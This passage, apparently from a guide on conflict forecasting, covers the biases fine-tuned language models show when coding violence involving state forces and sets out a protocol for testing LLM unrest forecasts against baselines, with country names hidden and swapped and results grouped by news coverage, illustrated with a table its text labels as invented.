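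Error rates give a better measure of the bias the models added. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA was 6.6 points less likely to recognise real violence against civilians when state forces were involved, and Mistral was 22.5 points less likely. AfroConfliBERT had the opposite bias in Cameroon, where it was 8.4 points more likely to mislabel other events as violence against civilians when state forces were involved. Training seems to have reduced the bias without removing it. For unrest forecasts, the remaining errors matter most when repression by the police or army is one of the inputs.

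Muki and Owolabi tested models with three to seven billion parameters because these are cheap to run. Larger current models may well code events more accurately without special training.

Even a perfect coder can't record a protest that the sources don't mention. In the three Chinese cities described earlier, domestic and international news reported fewer than 5 percent of ordinary protests. Language models can help find the rest only if they make new sources usable, such as local-language websites, radio transcripts or social media posts that nobody has had time to code. Each new source then needs the same checks as any other.

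### Testing a model before relying on it

A forecaster can test a language model in a few months. The test should check whether the model's accuracy changes when country names are hidden, whether the model is more accurate than a base rate, and whether its accuracy differs between well-covered and poorly covered places.

The first step is to write out the same kinds of evidence for every country. This might include monthly counts of protests and riots for the past two years, the time since the last riot, any election dates, and the exact threshold in the question. The model should give a probability, not a yes or no. It should also forecast months that haven't happened yet, since its training data may cover past months and a web search can return articles written after the event.

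The model then answers each question twice, once with the country's name and once without it. The unnamed version also has to leave out the names of leaders, parties and cities. If the model can often identify the country when asked, the remaining details still give it away. A third version, with the same figures under another country's name, isolates the effect of reputation. If the forecast is 10 percent for "Country A" and 40 percent when the same figures appear under Sudan's name, the name alone has added 30 percentage points.

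The model can search the web only in the named version, so the forecaster should run that version both with and without search to tell whether the name or the news made the difference.

The baselines are the country's own base rate, a persistence forecast, and a logistic regression that uses the same figures as the language model. If the evidence includes another model's forecast, that forecast is a baseline too. The evidence bundle in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* contains scores from two machine-learning models, and a language model could do well just by repeating them. Beating a baseline is hard. On ForecastBench's market questions, Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price.

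The forecaster should sort countries into coverage groups before seeing any results. The attention ratio is one way to sort them, but its denominator is ACLED's count, so the number of articles per capita on unrelated subjects would be a more independent measure. The Brier scores below are invented, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Well-covered countries | Poorly covered countries |
|---|---|---|
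| Country's base rate | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| Language model, unnamed, no search | 0.150 | 0.086 |
| Language model, named, no search | 0.138 | 0.097 |
| Language model, named, with search | 0.130 | 0.095 |

As before, scores are comparable only within the same group. In the first group, the well-covered countries, giving the model the country's name and letting it search both improve the forecast. In the second group, the name makes the forecast worse than the base rate, and search recovers little of the loss. Averaging across all the countries would have hidden this difference. The full system is therefore the better choice for well-covered countries, and the version without the country's name is better for the others.

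Detecting differences this small requires a lot of data. If riots occur in 5 percent of country-months, 30 countries followed for a year would have about 18 riot months. Divided evenly among three coverage groups, that is six per group, hardly more than the five escalations in Nemkova's heavily covered group. A hundred countries followed for two years would have about 40 per group. A forecaster who can't wait that long can start with a more common outcome, such as whether protests exceed their recent average.

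Finally, the forecaster should calculate the AUC separately for each country and average the results within each coverage group, so that a model's score does not rise just because it predicts more unrest in Haiti than in Poland. For the poorly covered group, the forecaster should also check a sample of months against an independent record, as described earlier.
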